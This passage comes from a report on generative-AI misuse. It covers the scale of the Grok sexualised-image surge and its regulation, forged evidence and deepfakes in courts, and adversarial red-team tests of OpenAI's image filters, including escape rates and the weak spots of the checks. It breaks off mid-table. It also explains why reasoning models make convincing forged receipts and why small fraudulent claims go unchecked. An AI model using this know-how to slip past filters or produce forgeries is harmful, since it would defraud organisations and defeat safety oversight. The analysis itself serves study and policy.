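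### How many images were there?

The figure of three million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December, and classified them using what it called "AI-assisted analysis". An image counted as sexualised if, for example, it showed someone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear.

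The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results of the analysis, which labelled 12,995 sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that were likely to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, so the estimated totals are 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 likely to show children.

The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the first total. The 95% margin is about 0.7 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

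Neither range allows for classifier errors, which could matter more. If the classifier wrongly labelled one image in a thousand as a sexualised picture of a child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors, unless people checked those images and removed them. It could also have missed teenagers who look like adults.

Two other analyses used different samples and definitions. Conger and colleagues, reporting for The New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. An earlier report, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), counted people in minimal attire.

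| Analysis | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

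In the AI Forensics sample, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. That makes about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%, or about 1.8 million images over nine days. Musk might dispute the Center's neutrality, since he sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X, though a court dismissed the case. But the newspaper's separate count makes it unlikely that the Center greatly exaggerated the scale.

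Other writers have made the Center's findings sound more certain than they are. In the passage SpaceDaily quotes, the Center refers to 23,000 images "that appear to depict children". Its own headline shortens this to "23,000 of children". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This turns a central estimate into a minimum and assumes that every image meets a legal definition, although the Center's criteria include swimwear.

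The larger figure has changed in a similar way. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million images as non-consensual. But the Center did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, and its definition would have covered consensual images such as Musk's picture of himself in a bikini.

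### What Grok added to existing tools

Tools such as the Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues described already let people make fake nudes with almost no skill. Current nudification sites are just as simple to use. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that gives users their first few images free in return for an email address.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a test of ten nudifier sites. The testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photograph. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Many sites could also turn a photograph into an explicit video.

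Grok mainly made sexual harassment with altered images more convenient and gave it an audience. Someone using a nudification site has to find it, upload a photograph and then post the result somewhere else. On X, the victim's own post often supplied the photograph, and a single request altered it and published the result where the victim and her followers could see it immediately. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudification tools had never had such distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) describes the abuse as moving from darker corners of the internet to a mainstream service.

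The amounts are harder to compare. At its peak in 2023, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, depicted 3,800 people in 43,000 sexual videos. The newspaper estimated that Grok posted about 40 times that number of sexualised images of women in nine days. But a pornographic video is usually more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini and took more work to make, so this ratio is a poor measure of the relative harm.

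According to Mantzarlis, the ten most popular nudification sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, or about 1.2 million a day. Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days the Center studied, or about 273,000 a day. If one visit in four or five to those sites produced an image, they would match Grok's rate, and they would do so all year. The true proportion is unknown, but Grok may not have made most of the sexualised images even at its height.

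The Grok case comes close to a natural experiment, because access to the tool changed abruptly while the number of people who wanted to harass others probably did not. Public sexualised images increased when editing became easy and fell when X restricted it. Musk also publicised the feature to a huge audience, so the feature alone did not cause the increase. Some users may have moved to Grok's app or to a nudification site after the restriction, so the fall does not show that they stopped. Traffic to those sites before, during and after the surge would help to show how many people used Grok instead of them. Many Grok users were joining a public trend and might never have visited a specialised site, so Grok probably increased the total number of people making these images.

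xAI's decisions seem to have mattered more than the type of model. Google's Nano Banana could also edit photographs through conversation in 2025, but it did not publish the edited images as replies to the people pictured. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. xAI also promoted a "spicy" mode for explicit content. A company with stricter safeguards could have offered the same editing ability with much less abuse.

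In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the platform's problem with such images went far beyond Grok and that X blocked his organisation's research into it. He quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

### Who the victims are

Politicians are among the few groups of victims that outsiders can count, because their names and photographs are public. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography or similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

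That proportion includes several kinds of exposure, and one person could fall into more than one category. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, or about 3% of women MEPs. Twenty-two members had portraits or biographies on pages that linked to a nudification tool. These pages put the photograph and the tool in one place, as Grok did on X, even if nobody has yet made an image. The largest category, with 37 members, covered search results whose content might have disappeared or never existed.

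Other counts are somewhat higher. In October 2026 the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). Greens/EFA's campaign page *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 politicians in Europe, 138 (94%) of them women. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that 99% of deepfake pornography in general targets women.

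Politicians have staff and can attract press coverage, unlike most of the ordinary users whose pictures Grok altered. A teenager whose classmate makes such an image may never appear in any count, for the reasons Raza gives. Even victims who know about an image usually have to find and report each copy themselves. Removing it may not end the exposure. Shultz and colleagues found that 26 members' names still appeared in search results for sites no longer online, including some authorities had seized.

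### Investigations under existing law

Regulators responded quickly to Grok, but the main cases have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and to take proportionate steps to prevent it. In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

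Ofcom's investigation was still open on 14 October, according to the last update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could view pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the problem, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content and concentrated on illegal content. It has made no finding against X so far and promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to block access to the site in the UK.

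Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover some chatbots. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act treats an AI image posted on a social network like any other post, but does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law restricts its action against standalone chatbots. The same image could therefore bring different legal duties depending on whether Grok posted it on X or delivered it privately.

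The European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the Commission argued that X may not have assessed those risks properly before it released Grok's image features in Europe. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not announced an outcome when she published her article on 3 December.

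Data protection authorities in Ireland, Italy and the UK were instead concerned that Grok may have processed people's photographs unlawfully when it sexualised them, according to Privacy International. Ireland's regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had a legal basis for using the data, had built in protections and had assessed the risks beforehand. This approach could apply to a bikini picture as well as a nude, because it concerns the use of an identifiable person's data. Governments in several other countries, including India, Indonesia and Japan, opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok.

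Victims and others can also go to court. Vergnolle mentions a lawsuit alleging that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and a complaint alleging that the company failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails".

### Removal deadlines and the EU ban

The United States, through the Take It Down Act, and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, as Shultz and colleagues note. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU's data protection law sets such a deadline. A deadline helps a victim who finds a picture on a slow or indifferent platform, but it is less useful against a surge like the one on X. At the Center's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have made another 547,200 (190 × 60 × 48) before the deadline for removing the first one passed.

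Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

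The ban also applies to general-purpose products. Kitson explains that providers may not offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against making such material. That rule could cover a chatbot like Grok as well as a site built only for nudification. Regulators will therefore have to decide how well safeguards must work to count as adequate.

The ban's wording may exclude many of the images that caused the scandal. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini does not show her intimate parts and does not obviously depict sexually explicit activity. X's own rule against "revealing clothing" is broader in this respect. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation could still change.

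Mantzarlis reports that on the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The only one that appeared to have closed was under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but many of these sites have little reason to comply until an authority acts against them.

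Proving a violation may also be difficult. Many sites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photograph has consented, and an inspector cannot easily tell whether the site checks any further. An inspector who tested the site with a real person's picture, without permission, would repeat the abuse, and the site might treat a picture of an AI-generated person differently. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see how the sites process images, or legally protecting testers who use photographs that people have donated for testing.

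### Were new laws needed?

Supporters of the ban argue that earlier rules acted too late. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led work on it, told Kitson that victims could previously seek a remedy only after discovering an image, and that the ban would stop the abuse "at source". Shultz and colleagues add that the Digital Services Act's strongest duties, including risk assessment, apply only to the largest platforms, such as X, while most of the harm they studied was on small sites, often based outside the EU.

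Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than enforcing existing ones. The Commission considered Grok's sexual content unlawful months before the ban, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said "This is illegal" at a press briefing quoted in Stocktwits' *Grok AI Is In The Spotlight Today*. If so, the EU already had grounds to act against X, and its failure to reach a decision in almost a year is hard to blame on a missing law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been targeted with deepfakes, told NewsIreland.EU that without enforcement the ban is "like a speed limit without speed cameras", though she supports it.

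The case for new law is strongest for small nudification sites and private chatbots, which older rules covered poorly. It is weaker for Grok's public replies on X, where large platforms already had duties and regulators could already fine them. In both cases the outcome depends on enforcement, which may be easier against the companies that help people find or run these tools than against the sites themselves. Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment providers and web hosts to share responsibility, and search engines to remove every result for a site that authorities have seized.

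The Commission has begun to look at some of those companies. On the day the ban took effect, it used the older law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps.

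## Can a fabricated document or recording pass as evidence?

Unlike a sexualised image, a forged receipt or recording works only if somebody accepts it as genuine. Fabricated recordings have already led to a criminal charge in Texas, although nobody has established that AI made them. The best-documented deepfakes in an American court were so crude that the judge noticed them herself. Any-to-any models could change this kind of misuse more than other kinds, because a convincing document needs many correct details at once, and a model that reasons and searches the web is better at producing them than earlier image generators were.

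### Why forgery depends on reasoning

To pass as evidence, a fabricated restaurant receipt for dishes at $18.50 and $24.00, with 8% tax, must show a total of $45.90. The restaurant must exist at the printed address and have been open on the printed date. A photograph of a damaged car must match the owner's account of the crash, the weather that day and the car model listed on the insurance policy. Earlier generators imitated the look of a document without working out its content, so they often produced garbled words and incorrect totals.

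Small gains in accuracy make a large difference when one mistake can expose a forgery. Suppose a document contains 20 checkable details and mistakes occur independently. A generator that gets each detail right 90% of the time will produce a flawless document in 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of attempts. At 99%, the figure is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 improves on earlier models in several ways that matter for faking documents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI designed it to handle small text, icons and interface elements, which were difficult for earlier models, and that it can produce images in the proportions of a phone screen. OpenAI advertised the launch with an AI-generated screenshot. The model can also use web search to find details such as a restaurant's address.

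A patient forger could already alter a real receipt in a photo editor and ask a text-only chatbot to check the sums. The new models mainly help people who lack the patience or skill to do this. Safeguards may not stop them, since commercial generators rarely refused such requests in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

A model can use reasoning to make a fabricated document consistent with itself and with public information, but reasoning cannot add a matching payment to a bank's records or a matching sale to a shop's.

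### Expense, insurance and refund claims

Employees send receipts to their employers, policyholders send photographs of damage to insurers, and customers send pictures of broken goods to shops. The organisation that pays is usually the only one that checks the evidence, and it may handle thousands of claims.

It often makes sense to pay a small claim without investigating. Suppose 2% of requests for a $50 refund are forged and a proper check costs $30. Each check would save the shop an average of 0.02 × $50 = $1, for a net loss of $29. At the same rate of forgery, checking a $20,000 insurance claim would save an average of $400, so the check would be worth its cost. A forged picture of a broken lamp therefore doesn't have to be very good to get a $50 refund. If forgery becomes easier, companies will probably get many more small false claims, at least until they change what they accept as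 proof.

Measuring that change is difficult. When a company pays a forged claim, it records an ordinary payment. Counts of rejected claims include only the forgeries that somebody noticed, and they rise when a company looks harder. Vendors of detection software also have a commercial reason to publish high figures.

Companies can protect themselves by relying less on images. An employer can match a receipt to a card payment, a shop can ask for the broken item back, and an insurer can send someone to inspect the damage. These checks work no matter how realistic the forgery is, but they inconvenience honest people, such as an employee who paid in cash.

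### A deepfake witness in California

Courts have an advantage over refund departments because the opposing party usually wants to expose a forgery. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs asked the court in March 2025 to rule for them without a trial, and supported the request with videos, photographs and screenshots. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

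Two of the videos appeared to show testimony from a woman named Geri Haas. Michael Berman, writing for the legal-technology group EDRM, says Kolakowski compared them with another exhibit that seemed to be a real recording of Haas. The accent, rhythm, gestures and choice of words were very different, and the mouth movements did not match the speech. The footage also looped, and Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* mentions an abrupt cut after which the woman's movements repeated.

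Other exhibits had simpler faults. A picture supposedly taken by a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said that one chat screenshot came from Instagram and another from a Zoom group chat, but both had the same menu bar, and the lettering in one was uneven. At a hearing in June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, said that some witnesses had died or that she could not contact them, which made Kolakowski more suspicious.

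Mendones later acknowledged that AI had been involved in the videos but blamed Haas for supplying them. Kolakowski did not believe her. The metadata of one video (the information stored with the file) indicated that the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus had recorded it, and Kolakowski pointed out that this phone cannot run Apple's AI features. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because people can make a deepfake with other software on another device. The bigger problem for Mendones was that a camera recording would not normally show an AI-generated witness.

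Berman compares the case with *Rossbach v. Montefiore* (2021), in which a forensic expert showed that an emoji in a supposed text message could not have appeared on the plaintiff's iPhone 5. The forgery was not a deepfake, but it failed for a similar reason: it conflicted with a fact about the device.

On 9 September 2025, Kolakowski dismissed the lawsuit "with prejudice", which means the plaintiffs cannot bring it again. She decided that a fine would be too mild and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe. She also thought that excluding only the proven fakes would not be enough, because others might go undetected. She later rejected a request to reconsider, according to Jeffrey in *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

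Courts are most likely to catch crude fakes, so we can infer little from this case about the quality of the fakes they miss. Kolakowski remained suspicious of four other exhibits but said that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to analyse them. Newer image models less often make mistakes such as mismatched lettering or a wrong menu bar. But even a good video would arouse suspicion if nobody could find the witness.

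### How often this happens in court

The US Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied (a 45% response rate), 15 (1.6%) said that somebody had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording in their court as a deepfake (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Most of the 15 had seen it happen once.

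These figures suggest that disputes over deepfakes are rare in federal courts, but they don't measure how many fakes are submitted. A judge would have answered yes if a lawyer had wrongly challenged a genuine video, and could not have reported a perfect forgery that nobody challenged. The survey also left out state courts, which heard *Mendones* and hear most family cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

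The Texas case came to light through the same survey. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings, and a federal grand jury indicted someone based on them. Prosecutors later dropped the case without a public explanation, and the fabrication was disclosed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. A federal grand jury hears the prosecution's evidence without the defence present, so nobody at that stage had both the opportunity and a strong motive to challenge the recordings.

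People also forge evidence without AI, sometimes on a large scale. *Order Granting Sanctions* (2026), from a federal lawsuit against a city, describes a report on 144 cleanup operations. Over 90% were affected by destroyed evidence or other breaches of the duty to share evidence with the opposing side. In most of the 144, somebody had modified or fabricated documents after the city knew it had to preserve them. The known deepfake cases add little to this existing problem.

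### How judges decide what a jury may see

American federal courts use a low standard for authenticity. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who knows the voice or saw the event is usually enough. The jury then hears both sides and decides what to believe.

An advisory committee of judges and lawyers has considered two changes to the rules of evidence. One is a draft Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes, which the committee's chair describes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A party who believes that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could reach that conclusion. If they did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than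 not authentic.

The difference matters in close cases. Suppose a judge thinks a recording has a 40% chance of being genuine, and that a reasonable jury could decide either way. The judge should normally let the jury hear it under the present rule, but would have to exclude it under the draft rule once the opponent had made the initial showing. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice would not usually change that, because a good fake can deceive an honest witness.

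The other proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that a party openly presents as AI output, so it would not address a forged video that someone claims came from a camera. Grossman and Grimm (2025) draw the same distinction between acknowledged and concealed AI evidence in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*. Under Rule 707, acknowledged AI output would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to human experts. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to prove that a doctor missed a disease.

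| Rule | Evidence it covers | What the parties must show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | Any item | A reasonable jury could find it genuine | In force |
| 901(c) | Items that a party says generative AI fabricated | The challenger must support the claim; the other side must then show that the item is probably authentic | Working draft |
| 707 | Acknowledged AI output offered without an expert | The output is reliable, which ordinarily requires an expert to explain it | Revised but not adopted |

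Neither change is close to taking effect. In May 2025, the committee voted 8–1 to publish Rule 707 for comment, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but decided to consult experts before asking for comments again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

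The committee heard from a panel on deepfakes at its 15 October meeting in Boston. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

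Furman's committee is waiting because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes, and a rule written too early could be out of date when it takes effect. Since making a rule takes years, the committee wants to keep a finished draft ready in case the problem grows.

Others doubt that courts will ever need a special rule. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford-based research centre, reports the argument that judges have dealt with faked photographs since the 1860s, first double exposures passed off as real and later Photoshopped images. Judges could also apply the present wording more strictly, for instance by refusing to accept a witness's word alone. *Deepfakes in Court* suggests using Rule 403, which already lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The American Bar Association likewise opposes Rule 707 as redundant because the rules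 on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

Canada has chosen this approach for now. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council published updated guidelines to help federally appointed judges with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidelines are not binding and explain how existing law applies to synthetic evidence.

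History supports part of this argument. Courts coped with Photoshop, and *Mendones* ended in dismissal without any new rule. But faking a photograph by double exposure took skill, while almost anyone can now make a deepfake, and the old safeguards depend on somebody having the money to investigate. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that forensic examination of every disputed voicemail or screenshot could severely slow courts and disadvantage people who cannot afford an expert. A large company can probably manage under the current rules, but a tenant or a parent in a custody case may not if they have no lawyer.

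Audrey Mitchell, then a law student at Berkeley, reviewed the few American cases involving alleged deepfakes and found that judges treated similar claims very differently. More guidance could make rulings more consistent even without a change to Rule 901.

The law professor Rebecca Delfino has proposed a larger change, having judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, she said studies were beginning to show that jurors cannot really detect deepfakes. The listening and viewing experiments described earlier support her, but they give little reason to think that judges would do better by looking and listening. Any advantage would have to come from judges' experience and their power to demand original files.

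### The liar's dividend

Good fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. As the public learns about deepfakes, a person caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly dismiss it as fake, without fabricating anything or having an AI tool. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend" in 2018.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving four politicians. Some then saw a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation or a deepfake. Most participants read about the scandal, but in two of the experiments some watched it on video.

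The denials worked when people had read about the scandal. In an experiment described in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, 44% of participants said they would not support the politician, but only 32% to 34% said so if they also saw a denial, a drop of about a quarter. The denial even influenced supporters of the opposing party. When people had watched the scandal on video, the researchers found no effect in most cases, probably because viewers could trust what they had seen instead of relying on a journalist's account.

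A newer experiment suggests that video may no longer offer this protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants a video of a politician's potentially scandalous behaviour, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Participants who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher. They were also more likely to think the video was fake, which statistically explained the higher ratings.

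The two results do not necessarily conflict. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie with an apology, which admits the behaviour and may make a politician look weak. Schiff and colleagues also compared it with silence, which better isolates the effect of the lie, and they measured support instead of perceived leadership. People may also have become more willing to believe that a video is fake as video generators have improved. Repeating the 2024 design with current viewers could separate these explanations.

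Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain. Someone must first establish that the recording is real, and a reliable record of the file's origin would help.

Courts have more control over claims that evidence is fake than voters do, because a judge can ask a lawyer what an accusation is based on. In 2019 a US appeals court ruled that a judge could stop a defendant from showing jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to his case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Kyla Lee (2026) reports in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that an Ontario judge rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated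 police body-camera footage.

But judges do not always intervene. In one American trial, the court let defence lawyers suggest to a government agent that a video might be AI-manipulated, although they could offer no evidence for this. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) calls for new jury instructions to stop parties from benefiting from this tactic.

The first step of draft Rule 901(c) has the same purpose, since calling a recording fake would not be enough to trigger an inquiry. But a demanding first step also makes it harder to challenge evidence that really is forged. The committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has listed eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and the absence of the original file. Brinsa points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording.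 The rest concern the file's history or other evidence, and the party accused of forgery may be the only one who has the original.

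## How do output filters work, and what do developers report?

An output filter checks generated content before the user sees it, whereas the defences described so far, such as phoning a relative or asking for an original file, only help after somebody has made a fake. OpenAI tested its image filters with prompts written to break its rules, and about 1% of the resulting images broke them and got through. The results do not show how well the filters catch forgery or fraud. Google's safety report for the first Gemini Omni model gives no comparable figures. Google's clearest safeguard for that model was to withhold speech editing.

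### How OpenAI checks an image

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes several layers of checks. In the first, classifiers flag requests that break OpenAI's policies, and the system refuses them. Stopping a harmful image at this stage probably takes the least computing power, because the system has not started drawing it. But a short request may contain little information about the finished picture, especially in thinking mode, where the model fills in many of the details.

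A second check covers what the user uploads. OpenAI trained a "safety reasoning model", which interprets both text and images, to apply its content policies to everything that goes into the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes an added step that analyzes the uploaded picture and the instruction together. Edits need this because a harmless picture and a harmless instruction may be harmful in combination, such as a class photograph and a request to put somebody in a swimsuit.

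The same safety model then examines the finished image and blocks it if it breaks the rules. This output filter can catch things the user never mentioned.

In the last step, account review, AI models and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts responsible. This cannot stop a first harmful image, but it helps against persistent users. If 0.9% of harmful requests succeed, someone who makes 100 of them can expect about one success, unless OpenAI closes the account first.

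### What the filters caught

OpenAI tested these layers with adversarial prompts designed to produce prohibited images, in both standard and thinking mode. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image violated policy. OpenAI then calculated what the request check and the image check would each have caught.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
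|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7% of all images) |
| Violations the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations the request check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations only the request check caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Violations either check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
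| Violations both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The image check caught most of the blocked images, but the request check caught some that it missed. If the two checks' errors were independent, both would have missed about 685 × 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 20 images in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode. The actual numbers were 27 and 58, so an image that gets past one check is, at most, slightly more likely to get past the other.

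OpenAI reports that overall, 99.1% of the adversarial prompts in standard mode led to a safe result, but 78% of the images did not violate policy even before filtering.

### Why reasoning barely changed what got through

Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images. OpenAI attributes this to training that teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe one, a method it calls "safe completions". But the filters' recall, the share of violating images they caught, was also lower. The share of all images that escaped equals the violation rate multiplied by the share of violations that the filters missed:

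- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

The two changes almost cancelled out. For every 1,000 images, thinking mode produced 153 fewer violations than standard mode, but nearly all of that reduction was in images that the filters would have stopped anyway. The number that got past the filters fell from 8.7 to 8.4 per 1,000, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this test.

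The most likely reason is that the reasoning model and the filters detect the same obvious requests. The model turns those into safe pictures, so the remaining violations are mostly ones that are harder to detect. The request check's recall fell furthest, from 77.2% to 47.8%, which fits this explanation because the remaining prompts would look more innocent. Thinking mode may also produce violations that are harder to detect from the same prompts. OpenAI could test this by comparing recall on only the prompts that led to violations in both modes.

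Reasoning is still useful as a backup. If every filter failed, standard mode would show users 220 violating images per 1,000 adversarial attempts, and thinking mode would show 67. This is also some evidence against the worry that better understanding only makes a generator riskier. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 relied on the surrounding system to block harmful images, but here the model itself avoided many of them.

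Uneven sampling weakens the comparison between the modes. Thinking mode produced so few violations at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. The total was 6,944 images, but two full runs would have made 6,224, so some prompts ran more often than others, and the card does not list which. If OpenAI repeated the prompts most likely to cause violations, the true rate for thinking mode is below 6.7%.

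Both modes also depend on the grader. The grader and the filter are AI models that apply OpenAI's policies, so they may miss the same harmful images. If both wrongly classify an image as harmless, it counts as a safe result, and running the same grader ten times does little to correct that kind of error.

### Images 2.5, Images 2.6 and the problem of changing tests

OpenAI tested the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, on the same prompts as Images 2.0. According to OpenAI, Sunburst showed a violating image for 1.09% of the prompts and Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither difference was statistically significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. There were probably few of these, since violating images rarely got through in any version. Sunburst's rate was a third lower than Images 2.0's, so it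 may well be safer, but the test was too small to establish this.

The share of prompts that led to a safe image rose significantly, from 75.2% to 77.0% for Sunburst and to 79.4% for Flare. As with thinking mode, more of the improvement came from changes in the images the model generated than from the filters catching unsafe ones.

The two cards also show why rates from different test sets are not comparable. The same product, Images 2.0, let through 0.9% in April and 1.64% in September. The September prompts may have been harder, the grader stricter or the safeguards different. Sunburst, the newer model, let through 1.09% in September. The September results suggest that Sunburst was at least as good as Images 2.0, but it would look worse if its rate were compared with the April one.

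An escape rate also depends on how many easy prompts a test contains. If OpenAI had added 3,112 harmless requests to the standard-mode test and none had produced a violation, the rate would have halved without any change to the product.

Images 2.6 followed on 4 November. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes faster generation, more precise editing and the ability to make GIFs. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, Images 2.6 has its own system card, which covers safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. The results for Images 2.5 may not apply to the new version, partly because a filter for animated GIFs has to account for how the frames fit together.

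### Where forgery and fraud fall

The Images 2.5 card also breaks its results down by policy, and the table shows those for Sunburst. The last column gives an approximate recall for each category, calculated by dividing the blocked share by the sum of the blocked and shown shares.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
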